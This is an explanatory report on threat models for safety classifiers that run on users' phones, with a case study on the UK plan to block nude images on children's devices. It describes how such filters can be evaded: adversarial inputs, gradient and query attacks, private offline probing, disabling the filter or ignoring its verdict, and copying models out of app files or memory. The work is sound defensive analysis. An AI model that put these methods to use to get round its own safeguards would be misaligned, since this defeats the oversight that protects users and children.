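# Threat models when a guardrail classifier runs on hardware the attacker owns

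## Guardrail classifiers and what changes when they run on a device

A guardrail classifier is a machine-learning model that labels content or requests as allowed or not allowed. It works alongside another system, such as a chatbot, an image generator or a messaging app, and the surrounding software uses the label to let the content through, block it, blur it or show a warning. *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison that Artificial Analysis ran with NVIDIA, distinguishes input guards from output guards. An input guard checks the user's request before it reaches the main model. An output guard checks the main model's answer before it reaches the user, because an innocent-looking request can still produce a harmful answer.

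A provider can run the filter on its own servers (a cloud filter), where users reach it only by sending inputs over the network. The provider can also ship the filter to the user's phone or computer, inside an app or the operating system. Ordinary phones already carry such filters. Google Messages detects and blurs nude images on the phone itself, according to Google's help pages. Apple gives app developers access to an on-device language model of about 3 billion parameters and supplies guardrails with it. These guardrails check both the model's input and its output, according to Apple's developer talk *Explore prompt design & safety for on-device foundation models* (2025).

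Where the filter runs matters for security because the person holding the phone may be the one the filter is meant to stop. That person can copy the filter, study it, test it in private or switch it off. A threat model (an account of who might attack a system, with what access and for what purpose) has to allow for all of this.

### From score to verdict

A filter computes a score for an input, compares the score with a threshold and returns a verdict. The score usually runs from 0 to 1, and a higher score means the content is more likely to break the policy.

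Shieldstral, a filter that the French AI company Mistral released in August 2026, is a convenient example of the arithmetic. As Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) explains, the developer writes the policy as a yes-or-no question, such as whether the content promotes physical violence. The model then computes one raw number for "yes" and one for "no", and a standard formula turns the gap between them into a score:

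$$s = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_{yes} - z_{no})}}$$

If the two numbers are equal, the score is 0.5. If "yes" leads by 2, the score is about 0.88.

The developer chooses the threshold, and the software blocks whatever scores above it. Suppose a filter scores ten messages. The five forbidden ones get 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.35, and the five allowed ones get 0.70, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05.

| Threshold | Misses (forbidden, let through) | False alarms (allowed, blocked) |
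|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 2 | 0 |

No threshold classifies all ten messages correctly, because one allowed message scores higher than two of the forbidden ones. Raising the threshold blocks fewer allowed messages but lets more forbidden ones through.

Real filters have the same overlap. litert-community's *Shieldstral-1.0-3B*, the page for a version of Shieldstral that runs on phones, gives results for 200 test items, half of them unsafe. With the threshold at 0.5, the filter caught about 96% of the unsafe items, and about 78% of the items it flagged were unsafe, which means roughly 4 misses and 27 false alarms. The right balance depends on the product. Artificial Analysis suggests accepting more false alarms in a child-safety tool and more misses in a creative-writing tool.

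An attacker who can read exact scores also knows how far each input is from the threshold. In the example, with the threshold at 0.50, the forbidden message at 0.60 gets through if rewording lowers its score by 0.10, while the one at 0.95 needs a drop of 0.45.

### One input, four stages

*SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences for AI on phones, divides an on-device system into four layers: the input interface, the model file, the runtime and the hardware. A photo that someone is about to send through a messaging app passes through all four.

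Input handling comes first. The app fetches the photo, resizes it to the dimensions that the model accepts and turns the pixels into numbers. Even these dull steps affect the verdict. The phone version of Shieldstral accepts only square images of 560 by 560 pixels, and litert-community compared two ways of making photos fit. On 100 test images, stretching them cost 8.5 points of F1 and padding them with a border cost 3.0. (F1 is a combined measure of how much forbidden content a filter catches and how many of its alarms are correct.)

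The app then needs the model file, which is stored on the phone. The file holds the trained weights, the network's structure, the input format and the labels, so it contains nearly everything that determines the filter's behaviour. The threshold is often a single number in the app's code.

The runtime is the software that runs the model. It loads the model file into memory, sets aside space for intermediate results and sends the calculations to the main processor, the graphics chip or a dedicated AI chip. The scores vary slightly depending on the chip. For Shieldstral, changing the chip moved the scores more than switching between two levels of compression did, so litert-community advises developers to tune any threshold other than 0.5 on the hardware that will run the filter.

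Finally, the hardware does the arithmetic, either in the phone's ordinary environment or in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the processor isolated from the rest of the device's software. The result goes back to the app, which blurs the photo or sends it.

With a cloud filter, the app on the phone sends the photo to the provider's servers and waits for an answer. The servers hold the model file, run the model and keep the intermediate results.

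| Stage | Who controls it in an on-device filter | Who controls it in a cloud filter |
|---|---|---|
| Input handling | Device owner | Device owner until the request leaves the phone, then the provider |
| Model file | Device owner, once the provider has shipped it | Provider |
| Runtime | Device owner | Provider |
| Hardware | Device owner, apart from any isolated part | Provider |

Control here means that a determined person could read or change the stage, though the effort required varies a great deal. In the cloud column, the owner still controls the last step if the server only returns a verdict and leaves the phone to act on it. A cloud filter is much stronger when the server also holds the content and can withhold it.

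### White-box access, black-box access and gradients

Security researchers classify attackers by what they know about a model. The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system and a black-box attacker as one with little or none, who may only be able to send inputs and observe the predictions. Full knowledge includes the training data, which does not ship with a filter. But when NIST discusses adversarial inputs, it counts knowledge of the model's structure and weights as white-box, and a device's owner can get both from a filter that runs on it.

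The weights matter because of gradients. A filter's score is a mathematical function of the input, and the gradient is the list of that function's slopes. For every pixel of an image, it gives the direction and the amount by which the score moves when the pixel gets slightly brighter. For an input $x$ and a small change $\delta$, the new score is approximately

$$s(x + \delta) \approx s(x) + \nabla s(x) \cdot \delta$$

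where $\nabla s(x)$ is the gradient. One pixel has a negligible effect. But a 560-by-560 image has 313,600 of them, and a great many tiny changes in the right directions can add up to a different verdict. An input that someone has altered so that a model misjudges it is an adversarial example, and in the case of images a person may see no difference at all.

Text is harder to alter in this way. An attacker can make a pixel one per cent brighter but cannot change a word by such a small amount, and the altered sentence must still mean what the attacker wants. NIST identifies these as the main challenges for attacks on text. Findings about image filters therefore do not carry over directly to chatbot filters.

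A black-box attacker cannot compute gradients, but can estimate them by sending many slightly different inputs and comparing the scores. Some methods need only the verdicts. According to NIST, recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, so keeping a cloud filter's weights secret is not enough to make it safe. The cloud's advantage is that every query reaches the provider's servers.

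A third route, called transfer, needs neither the target's weights nor many queries. An attacker makes an adversarial example that fools one model and tries it on another, which it may fool too. NIST cites several papers that explain this by the similar boundaries different models learn between classes. An attacker who gets a copy of the filter from one phone can therefore use it to make examples that may also work against the same filter on other phones, and against a related model if the provider runs one in the cloud.

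An attacker needs more than the model file to carry out a working attack. Models on phones normally come in an inference-only form, which computes scores but not gradients. Huang and colleagues describe research that has restored the ability to compute gradients, but they also stress that local access alone does not make a system exploitable. Developers may encrypt the model or use an unusual format, and the attacker must still get the altered input into the system. An owner who chooses what goes into the phone hardly faces that last obstacle, though it is a real one for an outsider.

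### Reasons for running a filter on the device

Privacy is the strongest reason to run a filter on the device, because a cloud filter has to receive everything it checks. In *MobileGrail*, Zhang, Li and Chen (2026) built an on-device filter for phone agents, which are AI programs that operate apps for the user. A cloud filter for such an agent receives every screen, including payments, private messages and medical records. Google makes a similar case for SafetyCore, the Android component behind the warnings in Google Messages. In *Understanding Android System SafetyCore*, Google promises that classification runs exclusively on the device and that it does not receive the results. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) points out that regulations in fields such as healthcare and finance typically limit the transfer of sensitive data to outside servers,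 so a cloud filter may not be an option there.

Running a guardrail filter on the device may save little time, because it avoids the trip across the network but a phone computes more slowly than a server. Zhang and colleagues measured a median of 4.7 seconds per check on a Snapdragon 8 Elite, a high-end phone chip, against 5.1 seconds for Gemini 3.8 Flash in the cloud, a gain of about 8%. Gemini is a general-purpose model, and a small dedicated filter on a fast server might well have been faster than the phone. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) reports that current guard models have 1 to 9 billion parameters and take on the order of seconds to run on an ordinary processor.

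An on-device filter also works without a connection. This matters most when the model it filters also runs on the phone. If a local chatbot depends on a cloud filter, the developer has to choose whether the chatbot stops or runs unfiltered when the phone is offline.

### Language-model filters small enough for a phone

Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4, which Meta released in late 2024, is an early example of a language-model filter that fits on a phone. It reads a request, or a request with its answer, and writes "safe" or "unsafe" followed by the categories of any violation. In *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4*, Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues (2024) describe shrinking it to about 440 MB, a seventh of its uncompressed size. They removed 4 of the network's 16 layers, narrowed the rest, and stored the weights in 4 bits instead of 16. They also cut the output vocabulary from 128,000 tokens to 20, since a filter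 needs little more than "safe", "unsafe" and the category numbers. To recover lost quality, they trained the small model to imitate a Llama Guard with 8 billion parameters.

On a Motorola Razr phone, the compressed model produced its first token within 2.5 seconds. On Meta's internal English test, it reached an F1 of 0.904 with a false-alarm rate of 8.4%, slightly better than the uncompressed version (0.899 and 9.0%). The 8-billion-parameter model did clearly better, at 0.939 and 4.0%. Compression hurt performance more in some languages than in others. In French, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.2% to 7.2%. Fedorov and colleagues recommend the larger model where developers have the resources for it, and they warn that the small one may be vulnerable to adversarial attacks.

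By 2026 developers could fit more onto a phone. Shieldstral has 3 billion parameters, and its 4-bit text version takes up 2.20 GiB. On an iPhone 17 Pro, litert-community measured about 1.8 seconds for a verdict on a short text with the model already loaded and warm. Developers can give Shieldstral a new policy in plain language without retraining it. On the 200 test items, the compressed version running on an ordinary processor gave the same verdict as the full-precision original 98% of the time, so someone who studies the phone copy learns a good deal about the original. MobileGrail, from November 2026, judges an agent's actions instead of text alone, and it stopped 76.2% of violations in its makers' own benchmark.

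### What the provider gives up

A provider that moves a filter from its servers to the user's device can no longer keep the model secret, control how it runs, see attempts to bypass it, or correct it quickly.

A filter loses its secrecy on a device because the model file leaves what Huang and colleagues call the "developer-controlled boundary". Users of a cloud filter see only its answers. The owner of a device may obtain the weights, the structure and the threshold, and with a filter like Shieldstral the text of the policy too. How much this matters depends on how secret the model was to begin with. Anyone can download Llama Guard or Shieldstral, so a provider that uses either one unmodified has little to hide beyond its threshold and its policy, even in the cloud. Even so, research on defences has concentrated on theft. Among the 71 works that Tsiatsikas and colleagues reviewed, half of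 the defences protect intellectual property. Adversarial attacks make up about a third of the attack papers, but no defence paper in the review addresses them.

The provider also loses control of execution. On its own servers, it knows which model ran and on what input. On a phone, the owner can replace the model file, skip the check or change the app so that it ignores the classifier's verdict. This tampering works equally well however accurate the classifier is, so improving accuracy does not prevent it.

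The privacy described above also keeps the provider from seeing attempts to evade the filter. A cloud provider can count a user's queries, notice a thousand near-identical images and suspend the account. But an owner can test inputs on a private copy of the filter, a practice known as offline probing, without sending the provider any queries. Google's promise that it does not receive SafetyCore's results protects honest users, but it also means that those results cannot alert Google to someone searching for inputs the filter misses.

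Fixing a guardrail classifier takes longer when it runs on devices, because each copy has to be updated separately. In the cloud, the provider can change a threshold or replace a model, and every user's next request goes through the new version. In February 2026, Apple announced improved guardrails that block harmless content less often, along with a new on-device language model that people get when they update to iOS 26.4. Someone who has found a weakness in an on-device filter has a good reason to delay the update.

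## Identifying the attacker and the device the attacker owns

The attacker may be an owner who delays an update to keep a weakness open, but many filters protect the owner. Google Messages blurs incoming nude images and warns users who are about to send one, as the policy newsletter privacyx notes in *Scanning the Screen*. The blur benefits an owner who receives an image, and the sender has a reason to defeat it. But an owner who is sending an image may want to bypass the filter.

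A threat model starts by identifying who the filter protects, who it protects them from, and who holds the device. These facts determine which parts of the phone the attacker can reach, and therefore which defences are worth using.

### Four kinds of attacker

The most powerful attacker is someone who holds the device and wants to escape its filter, for example to get a local chatbot to answer a forbidden request. This person has an owner's full control and needs to succeed on only one phone. Switching the filter off there works as well as fooling it.

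The person holding a device is limited by their skill and the device's locks. The holder is not always the administrator, since a parent may control the settings of a child's phone and an employer those of a work phone. HMD, which makes a children's phone called the Fuse, promises that a child cannot bypass its protections. In September 2026, the British digital-rights organisation Open Rights Group reported in *Nudity scanning tech will leave us more exposed* that the Fuse had gone off sale after serious flaws were discovered. A researcher said the flaws could expose a child's live location and let someone disable the protections. Few children could find such a flaw, but many could follow instructions for using one that somebody else had found.

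An outsider may instead study a copy of the filter on their own device and then target other people's devices. A person who sends unwanted nude images to strangers could do this with an ordinary phone of the same model as the target's. The outsider has full access to their own phone, but on the target's phone they control only the content they send. They cannot switch off the target's filter or read its scores, and the target may block them after one failed attempt. The attack also depends on inputs crafted against one copy of the filter working against another.

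Someone else may want the filter to block innocent content. Open Rights Group warns that a bad actor could engineer lawful images to set off a blocking system. For instance, a person who wanted to suppress a news photograph might circulate an altered version that looks the same but that phones block. This attacker has the same access as the outsider but also needs people to share the altered version rather than the original. Lowering the filter's threshold to catch more forbidden content makes the attack easier, since an allowed image then needs a smaller change to be blocked.

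The harm from a false alarm depends on what the software does next. Client-side scanning checks content on the user's device before a messaging app encrypts it, and privacyx points out that earlier proposals for it would have alerted law enforcement. A false alarm in such a system could put an innocent person under suspicion. A filter that only blocks content does not alert the police, but it can still stop a patient from sending a photo to a doctor.

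The remaining attacker is malicious software on a victim's device. Its operator may want to switch the filter off, change its verdicts or see the private content it checks. *Low-cost Android phones are arriving with malware that owners can’t uninstall* (Markovic, 2026) describes Midnight Mimosa, which comes in the firmware (built-in software) of cheap Android phones. It commits advertising fraud and turns the phones into relays for other people's internet traffic. Malware in the firmware is also well placed to interfere with a filter.

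Malware has to get onto the phone first, and the operating system normally stops an ordinary app from reading other apps' files. Malware that controls the whole system can probably read the photo gallery directly, so the filter gives it little it doesn't already have. It is more useful to check whether the filter exposes photos or results to ordinary apps that could not otherwise see them.

### Input-level, model-level and execution-level adversaries

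The survey by Huang and colleagues classifies attackers by the part of the system they can reach. An input-level adversary controls the data the model judges but does not change the model or the surrounding software. This attacker may know only what kind of input the model takes and what its labels mean, or may also know its weights and structure.

A model-level adversary can access the model file and does not rely on controlling the inputs. The adversary aims either to copy the model or to alter its weights or structure so that it gives the answers they want on ordinary content.

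An execution-level adversary observes or interferes with the model while it runs, to recover the model, its intermediate results or the user's private data. For example, an encrypted model has to be readable in memory before the phone can use it, so the attacker can try to copy it from there.

Huang and colleagues find model-level access realistic, because anyone can install the app on their own phone and analyse the file there. Execution-level access is realistic on the attacker's own phone but much harder to get on someone else's phone or inside isolated hardware. They consider control of the inputs a strong and less practical assumption, because the phone's user normally decides what goes into the model.

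That last judgement fits one of their examples, an app that checks photos for skin cancer. The user takes the photo and wants a correct answer, so an attacker can't easily interfere. It fits guardrail filters less well, because the user may be the attacker, and a messaging filter checks images that strangers choose.

| Attacker | Chooses the input? | Has the model file? | Controls the running software? |
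|---|---|---|---|
| Holder escaping the filter | Yes | Yes | Yes, except any isolated part and whatever an administrator has locked |
| Outsider targeting other phones | Only what the target receives | Yes, a copy | Only on the outsider's own phone |
| Person causing false alarms | Only what the target receives | Yes, a copy | Only on that person's own phone |
| Malware on a victim's phone | Sometimes | If its permissions extend that far | If it has system-level control |

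The survey by Huang and colleagues lists tampering with a model's outputs among the things a defence should prevent, but it describes the execution-level adversary mainly as someone trying to recover secrets. A threat model for a guardrail also has to explicitly include an owner who has no interest in secrets and makes the app ignore the classifier's verdict.

Huang and colleagues also describe research in which a modified app altered images before the model received them, without changing the model file. They consider this attack impractical and detectable once the app is on another person's phone. When owners modify the app on their own phones, there is no victim who might notice.

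### The UK plan to block nude images on children's phones

On 8 June 2026 Keir Starmer, then British prime minister, gave Apple and Google three months to act to stop children from taking, sharing or viewing nude images on smartphones and tablets. The UK government's *New plans to stop children taking, sharing or viewing nude images* called on the companies to activate existing features or build new ones that detect and block such images. Adults could lift the block by verifying their age. If the companies did not comply, the government would legislate. privacyx reports that the law would include fines and that ministers were exploring criminal liability for executives as a last resort.

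The same day, a minister told the House of Commons that the protections should be part of the operating system and cover the camera, messaging apps, search and file sharing (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Apple's and Google's existing tools were much narrower. In June they focused on the companies' own messaging and video-calling services and did not cover the camera, according to privacyx.

On 8 September the culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, told Parliament that the companies had not done enough. In *Lisa Nandy's statement on protecting children online*, she credited them with changing their operating systems and making progress towards blocking nude images on children's devices instead of blurring them. She still committed the government to legislating through an Act of Parliament, but said it would reconsider whether a law was needed if the companies built the protections first. Figueiredo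 (2026) reported in *UK law for device-level child protections now in the works* that officials had instructions to start drafting, but that Nandy gave no timetable.

The UK government's *UK to have world's strongest online child safety laws*, a press release from the following day, sets out the principles of the law:

- It must be impossible for anyone under 18 to take, view or send nude images, using any feature of the device, including the camera and third-party apps.
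- The filter must be on by default, so that parents do not have to do anything.
- The only way to lift it must be for an adult to pass a robust age check.

The government also intends to require apps to prevent children who use them from accessing or sharing nudity. The Next Web's *UK will legislate to make Apple and Google block nude images* lists questions that were still undecided in September, including which devices the law would cover and how companies would verify age.

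*UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* (Martin, 2026) reports that Ofcom, the regulator that enforces the Online Safety Act, said it had no powers to regulate devices when it finalised new rules under the Act on 16 November. A general duty to build the filter into phones therefore depends on the promised bill.

### A child, a sender and an adult owner

A 17-year-old who wants to send a nude photo to a partner is both the person the filter protects and the attacker trying to get around it. The teenager holds the phone but has less control over it than an adult owner would, and so has to falsify the age check, find a flaw or use another device.

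Using another device may well be the easiest way around the classifier. privacyx notes that it is unclear whether the plan extends to laptops or smart glasses. It also quotes Chris Stokel-Walker's figures in New Scientist that about 10% of devices in use worldwide lack the version of iOS that Apple's warning system needs, and about 5% have a version of Android too old for Google's. A teenager with an old phone could avoid the classifier without knowing anything about how classifiers work.

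A 12-year-old whom an adult has groomed online may hold the same phone, but the main attacker in this case is the adult, who is somewhere else. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse material, deals with many such cases. In IWF's *On-device nudity detection has ‘powerful role to play’* (2026), its head of hotline describes people who coerce children into making images and record them from anywhere in the world. The adult has the motive and time to study an identical phone, and the child may follow the adult's instructions on the real one. A defender should therefore assume an attacker with the adult's knowledge and the child's access. Any bypass that an adult can explain in a chat is then a practical attack, even if no child would have discovered it.

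An adult who sends nude images *to* a child is an ordinary outsider. The filter on the sender's phone gives no protection because any adult can lawfully have it removed, so protection depends on the child's phone recognising the image when it arrives. The sender can test images privately on another phone but cannot tamper with the filter on the child's.

Many offenders are under 18. IWF's *Collective recommendations for tackling online CSEA* (2026), a joint paper on child sexual exploitation and abuse, quotes the children's charity NSPCC as saying that offenders include teenagers and other children. According to the privacyx analysis, 52% of cases involve children aged 10 to 17 offending against other children. An image sent by one of these children would have to pass a filter on the sender's phone and another on the recipient's, but two copies of the same model will usually miss the same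 image.

An adult owner who has passed the age check is not an attacker, because the plan lets that person take and send nude images. An adult who disables the filter to avoid the check breaks the rule, but this exposes a child only if the phone later goes to one or the method spreads. Adult owners face risks from false alarms, malware and the company that handles the identity documents.

The same adult becomes the main attacker if the filter is meant to stop child abuse images instead of nudity in general. Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026) records a March proposal in the House of Lords to require phones and tablets supplied in the UK to have technology that blocks people from viewing, making or livestreaming such images. Nobody gains a right to this material by proving their age, so the filter would have to withstand an owner with full control of the phone, a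 strong motive and as much time as they want. Evidence that a filter holds up against most 12-year-olds is almost useless for judging whether it would hold up against this person.

Under section 121 of the Online Safety Act, Ofcom can order a company to use accredited software to find child abuse material, including in private messages. Martin reports that Ofcom has not ruled out using this power to require client-side scanning. The government's accuracy standards for accreditation came into force only in September, and by mid-November Ofcom had not announced any accredited tool. A defender would need to know more than a tool's accuracy on ordinary images, because the people it is meant to catch could have copies of it.

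### The case for the plan and the case against it

The argument for blocking on the device is that it acts before an image exists. The National Crime Agency (2026) says that offenders can use such images for blackmail, humiliation and repeated exploitation, and that preventing children from taking or sharing them could stop abuse before it starts. Taking an image down afterwards is often too late. The sponsor of the March amendment pointed out in the Lords debate that people watch livestreamed abuse as it happens.

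Child sexual abuse material often involves the child's own camera. In 2025 the IWF acted on 311,610 reports of such material, and 266,397 of them (85%) contained at least one "self-generated" image or video, meaning one in which no abuser was physically present. The IWF dislikes the term because it appears to blame the child.

Nandy told Parliament that 91% of *images* were self-generated, but the government's press release gives 91% as the share of *reports* in 2024 that contained such content. Counted individually, self-generated material made up 25% of the criminal images and 45% of the criminal videos that the IWF confirmed in 2025. That is still a lot of abuse for a camera filter to prevent, but the 91% figure does not mean that a filter could have prevented nine in ten images.

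The IWF and the government also set different standards for success. The IWF expects blocking to make new abuse images "much harder" to create and wants it alongside checks by platforms, since no single measure is enough. An on-device filter can plausibly meet that standard, because stopping most children most of the time prevents real harm even if a skilled owner can remove the filter. The government's standard is "impossible", which no classifier can meet even when nobody is attacking it. A threat model based on that standard would have to include every determined teenager and every coerced child with expert help.

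Privacy critics focus on a different attacker, whoever controls the filter. Open Rights Group argues that once scanning software is on every phone, expanding the categories it detects would be fairly easy. This argument is technically sound, because an operating-system update could deliver a new policy to millions of phones, and a filter like Shieldstral would not need retraining. A government would still need the legal power to demand the change. privacyx considers the case for device-level protection strong, but faults ministers for not addressing safeguards against later expansion.

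Ministers reply that the companies must protect privacy and collect no data. That addresses the fear that someone will see the photos, but not the objection that a phone would block people from sending them. Open Rights Group says a filter might wrongly block medical images, breastfeeding support, sex education and life drawing. In a statement quoted by privacyx, the messaging company Signal objects to making people prove their age or accept scanning in order to communicate. ITIF's *UK's Latest Online Safety Proposal Would Further Erode Privacy and Free Speech* (2026), from a technology-policy think tank, argues that the loss of privacy and anonymity threatens free speech, and calls for more targeted measures.

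Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, called client-side scanning "the least evil approach" but warned that it creates an infrastructure for scanning messages. The Next Web quotes his remarks from The Guardian.

The HMD Fuse phone uses protections called HarmBlock+. The government had cited HarmBlock, software from the British firm SafeToNet, as evidence that blocking nude images is already feasible. Open Rights Group accepts that other safety systems will not necessarily have the Fuse's flaws. But software with deep access to a child's camera and messages gives an outsider something new to attack, and the phone would not have caused the reported exposure of a child's location without its safety features.

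Open Rights Group would prefer filters that parents choose to turn on, or that come only on devices sold for children. This would protect fewer children, because some parents would never turn the filter on. It would also change who attacks the filter. A default filter on every phone gives millions of adults a reason to look for a way around it. Some of them are skilled and willing to publish what they find, and a child can use a published method as easily as an adult can. Most of those adults would have no reason to attack an opt-in filter.

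## Judging whether the model can be copied from the device

A copy of the model would be very useful to a skilled adult trying to get around a default filter. The installed app already lets the device's owner try inputs and see which ones it blocks. A separate copy also gives exact scores, lets the attacker run thousands of tests automatically, and may allow gradient attacks. Security researchers use the term "model extraction" for obtaining such a copy, and a threat model needs an estimate of how likely extraction is.

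Whether the model can be copied well enough depends on what the attacker needs. Research on extraction often assumes a thief who wants to save money, and one vendor of face-recognition models charged $50,000 to $200,000 a year for a licence to run them offline. Someone trying to evade a guardrail may need only a copy that gives nearly the same verdicts. If the guardrail is an unmodified public model such as Llama Guard, the attacker can download it instead of extracting it.

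### Stored files, running models and physical signals

An attacker can read the model's stored files, observe the model while it runs, or measure physical signals from the chip. *All You Need to Know About On-Device ML Model Extraction* (Nayan, Guo and colleagues, 2024) sorts published attacks in a similar way. It also includes imitating a model by querying it, which works against cloud filters too.

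Reading stored files takes the least access. Anyone can download an app, and a program can search thousands of apps for models. To observe a running model, the attacker must control the device and get the app to use the model. Measuring physical signals usually requires equipment close to the chip and a second, identical device to practise on. Nayan and colleagues conclude that only searching stored files works on a large scale.

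### Why an encrypted model has to be readable somewhere

Encryption turns the model file into data that is meaningless without a key. A processor cannot judge a photo with meaningless data. At its simplest, a step in a neural network multiplies each input value $x$ by a weight $w$ and adds up the results:

$$z = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n$$

Calculating with encrypted weights gives the wrong result, so the phone has to decrypt them first, which requires access to the key.

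The provider of an on-device filter has to give the phone everything it needs to read the model, and the phone belongs to the possible attacker. The sender of an encrypted message, by contrast, trusts the recipient and wants to keep everyone else out. Encrypting the model still stops someone who has only the downloaded file, but it does much less against someone who can inspect the app's memory after decryption.

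Adding more layers of encryption does not prevent copying, because the phone has to remove all of them to run the model. In *Mind Your Weight(s)*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020) recovered models from the memory of a loan app that had encrypted each model, bundled them together and encrypted the bundle again.

With a trusted execution environment, the weights can stay encrypted in ordinary memory and become readable only inside an isolated part of the processor, which the phone's owner normally cannot inspect. Obfuscation has a limit similar to encryption's. Huang and colleagues point out that however a developer disguises the weights and structure, the pieces must still combine into the original function when the model runs, which can give an attacker something to recover. Some cryptographic methods compute directly on encrypted data, but Nayan and colleagues consider them far too slow for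 real applications.

### How often developers leave models unprotected

The historical baseline comes from Sun and colleagues, who collected 46,753 Android apps from Google Play and two Chinese app stores and found 1,468 that contained machine-learning models. Of these, 602 (41%) stored their models without encryption, so copying one took little more than downloading and unpacking the app. Encryption was least common on Google Play, where only 26% of the apps with models used it.

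Nayan and colleagues repeated the search on about 210,000 app packages from 2020 onwards. They found 16,500 model files, about 3,000 of them distinct. About 49% of all files and 34% of distinct models were unprotected. The fall from 41% in the 2020 study to 34% does not show that protection improved, because the earlier study counted apps rather than models. Within the newer collection, the unprotected share rose over the years.

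These percentages are useful for judging a product whose design is unknown. A developer assessing their own filter can check whether the file is encrypted. The averages also cover different kinds of models, many of which track faces or read bank cards, and a company may protect a safety filter more carefully than a camera effect.

Building the filter into the operating system, as the UK government wants, does not keep the model file secret either. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (2026) surveys the hundreds of models Apple ships with its devices. Apple does not document their file format and scatters them across dozens of system folders. Collecting them automatically requires Apple's firmware files or a phone with its built-in restrictions removed. This is more work than unpacking an app, but it does not require breaking into anyone else's device. For Google's SafetyCore, *Breaking SafetyCore*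 (2025) reports recovering the model from stored files alone.

A defender should also list everything besides the weights that affects the verdict, because word lists and rules can leak too. In 2025 someone using the name BlueFalconHD published readable copies of the safety rule files for Apple's AI features in *Decrypted Generative Model Safety Files for Apple Intelligence*. A list of banned words is also easier to use than a file of weights, since a person can read it and see what is missing.

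### Recovering encrypted models from running apps

Sun and colleagues then tried to recover encrypted models from running apps. They selected 82 apps and allowed two hours for each. They got the model running in 29 apps and recovered it from 18. The paper gives this as 66%, but 18 is 62% of the 29 apps and only 22% of the original 82.

The true rate may have been higher, because the researchers deliberately used simple methods and a more skilled attacker might have recovered more. It may also have been lower, because they gave priority to apps that looked easy. Some camera apps took less than an hour, while some loan apps could take several hours because they loaded their models only after the user registered with a local phone number and bank account.

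When Nayan and colleagues tried the same method on 10 encrypted models, they recovered no complete, usable model. Some apps blocked inspection, and others never ran the model or required a registration that the researchers could not complete. The researchers also had trouble finding where a model began and ended in memory. Ruimin Sun worked on both studies, so unfamiliarity with the original work probably didn't cause the failures.

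Ten models are too few to give a reliable rate, and several of the obstacles were unrelated to protecting the model. For example, a foreign researcher without a local bank account may be unable to open a loan app that a local customer can open. A guardrail filter runs whenever someone takes a photo or sends a message, so it is easier to trigger than a loan app's model, and a defender should not count on the attacker being unable to trigger it.

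Tsiatsikas and colleagues contrast these failures with a much more successful automated tool, whose developers reused the models in 1,250 of 1,511 popular apps, or 83%. Reusing a model means getting it to run for the attacker's purposes, which is easier than recovering and understanding its weights. Reuse may be enough for someone who wants to test inputs against a filter in private.

Huang and colleagues nevertheless consider extraction "far from trivial". Developers can write their own encryption and use unusual software to run the model, which makes it harder to recognise the file, decrypt it and rebuild a complete model. The survey distinguishes between accessing a model file and recovering the model, since owners can always access a file on their own phone but may find that no standard program can open it.

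Even a complete model may be of little use to someone who doesn't know what input it expects or what its output numbers mean. Sun and colleagues found a malware-detection app that relied on this, encrypting the description of the model's inputs but not the model. They recovered the description too. A custom format therefore adds work for the first person who analyses it, but much less for anyone who gets that person's notes.

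### Whether published attacks and defences still work

Nayan and colleagues also checked how much of the extraction research others could reproduce. They gave two graduate students up to a week to get each project with public code working. According to their tables, they reproduced 8 of 25 attacks and 16 of 25 defences. They had the least success with the 14 attacks that rely on indirect signals, such as timing, memory activity or power use. Only three of these had public code, and the team reproduced two.

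One of the two signal-based attacks matched its published results on the original test models but failed on models from the collection of real apps. The team could not run the other attack on those models because it supported only four outdated types of hardware.

All seven defences for protecting stored files worked, and encrypting a small model took a fraction of a second on a phone. Another defence, which runs part of the model in a trusted execution environment (TEE), worked on the models from its own paper. But it needed a lot of manual setup, and the team could not test it on the models they had collected.

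Many projects failed because of missing code, dead download links or old software libraries. A determined attacker could fix some of these problems or write a new tool, and AI coding agents have made such repairs easier since 2024. The results are good evidence that a published attack may not be ready to use, but much weaker evidence that a particular filter is safe.

The vendors that Sun and colleagues contacted had not planned very carefully for extraction. The researchers wrote to 12 major companies whose models had leaked, including Google, Facebook and Tencent, and five replied. One had not known that its models could leak, and another had not understood the consequences. Two said they had no practical way to protect their models, and one of them was waiting for better hardware support. The fifth was already encrypting its models and began work on stronger protection.

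One of the vendors without a practical solution assumed that malicious users might eventually obtain some model data, but not in a form they could use. That assumption may be reasonable for a company worried about competitors, but the defender of a guardrail would have to check whether even partial data helps someone find content the filter misses.

### What physical signals reveal

A chip's power use and electromagnetic emissions vary slightly with the numbers it processes. An attacker who knows the inputs can record many runs and look for the weights that best explain the measurements. Researchers have used this approach since the 1990s to recover secret keys from devices such as smart cards.

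*Neural Network Extraction Through Physical Side Channels* (Horváth, Lauret and colleagues, 2024) reviewed attempts to do the same with neural networks. Researchers had recovered complete architectures (the number, type and size of a network's layers), but only when the network resembled common designs. The review's general threat model also assumes that the device has no countermeasures against side-channel measurements.

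Recovering the weights is harder. Most studies stopped at the first layer, and an error there distorts the estimates for every later layer. In simulations with MobileNet, an image classifier designed for phones, Horváth and colleagues found that a copy needed an extraction accuracy of 99.94% to keep its classification accuracy above about 78%. The best existing methods reached 99.75%. Binary networks, whose weights can take only two values, were the exception, and the best attack on one recovered every weight it targeted.

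*ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026) simulates an attacker who has noise-free traces, which are recordings of the signal from individual runs. The attacker wants a copy that is about as accurate as the original, even if some weights are wrong.

| Target | Layers to recover | Noise-free traces | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key of the AES cipher | – | Fewer than 10 | Recovered |
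| Small image classifier | 8 | 5,000 | Working copy |
| VGG-11 image classifier | 11 | 20,000 | Working copy |
| ResNet-18 image classifier | 21 | 200,000 | No full copy, at a computing cost above $5,000 |

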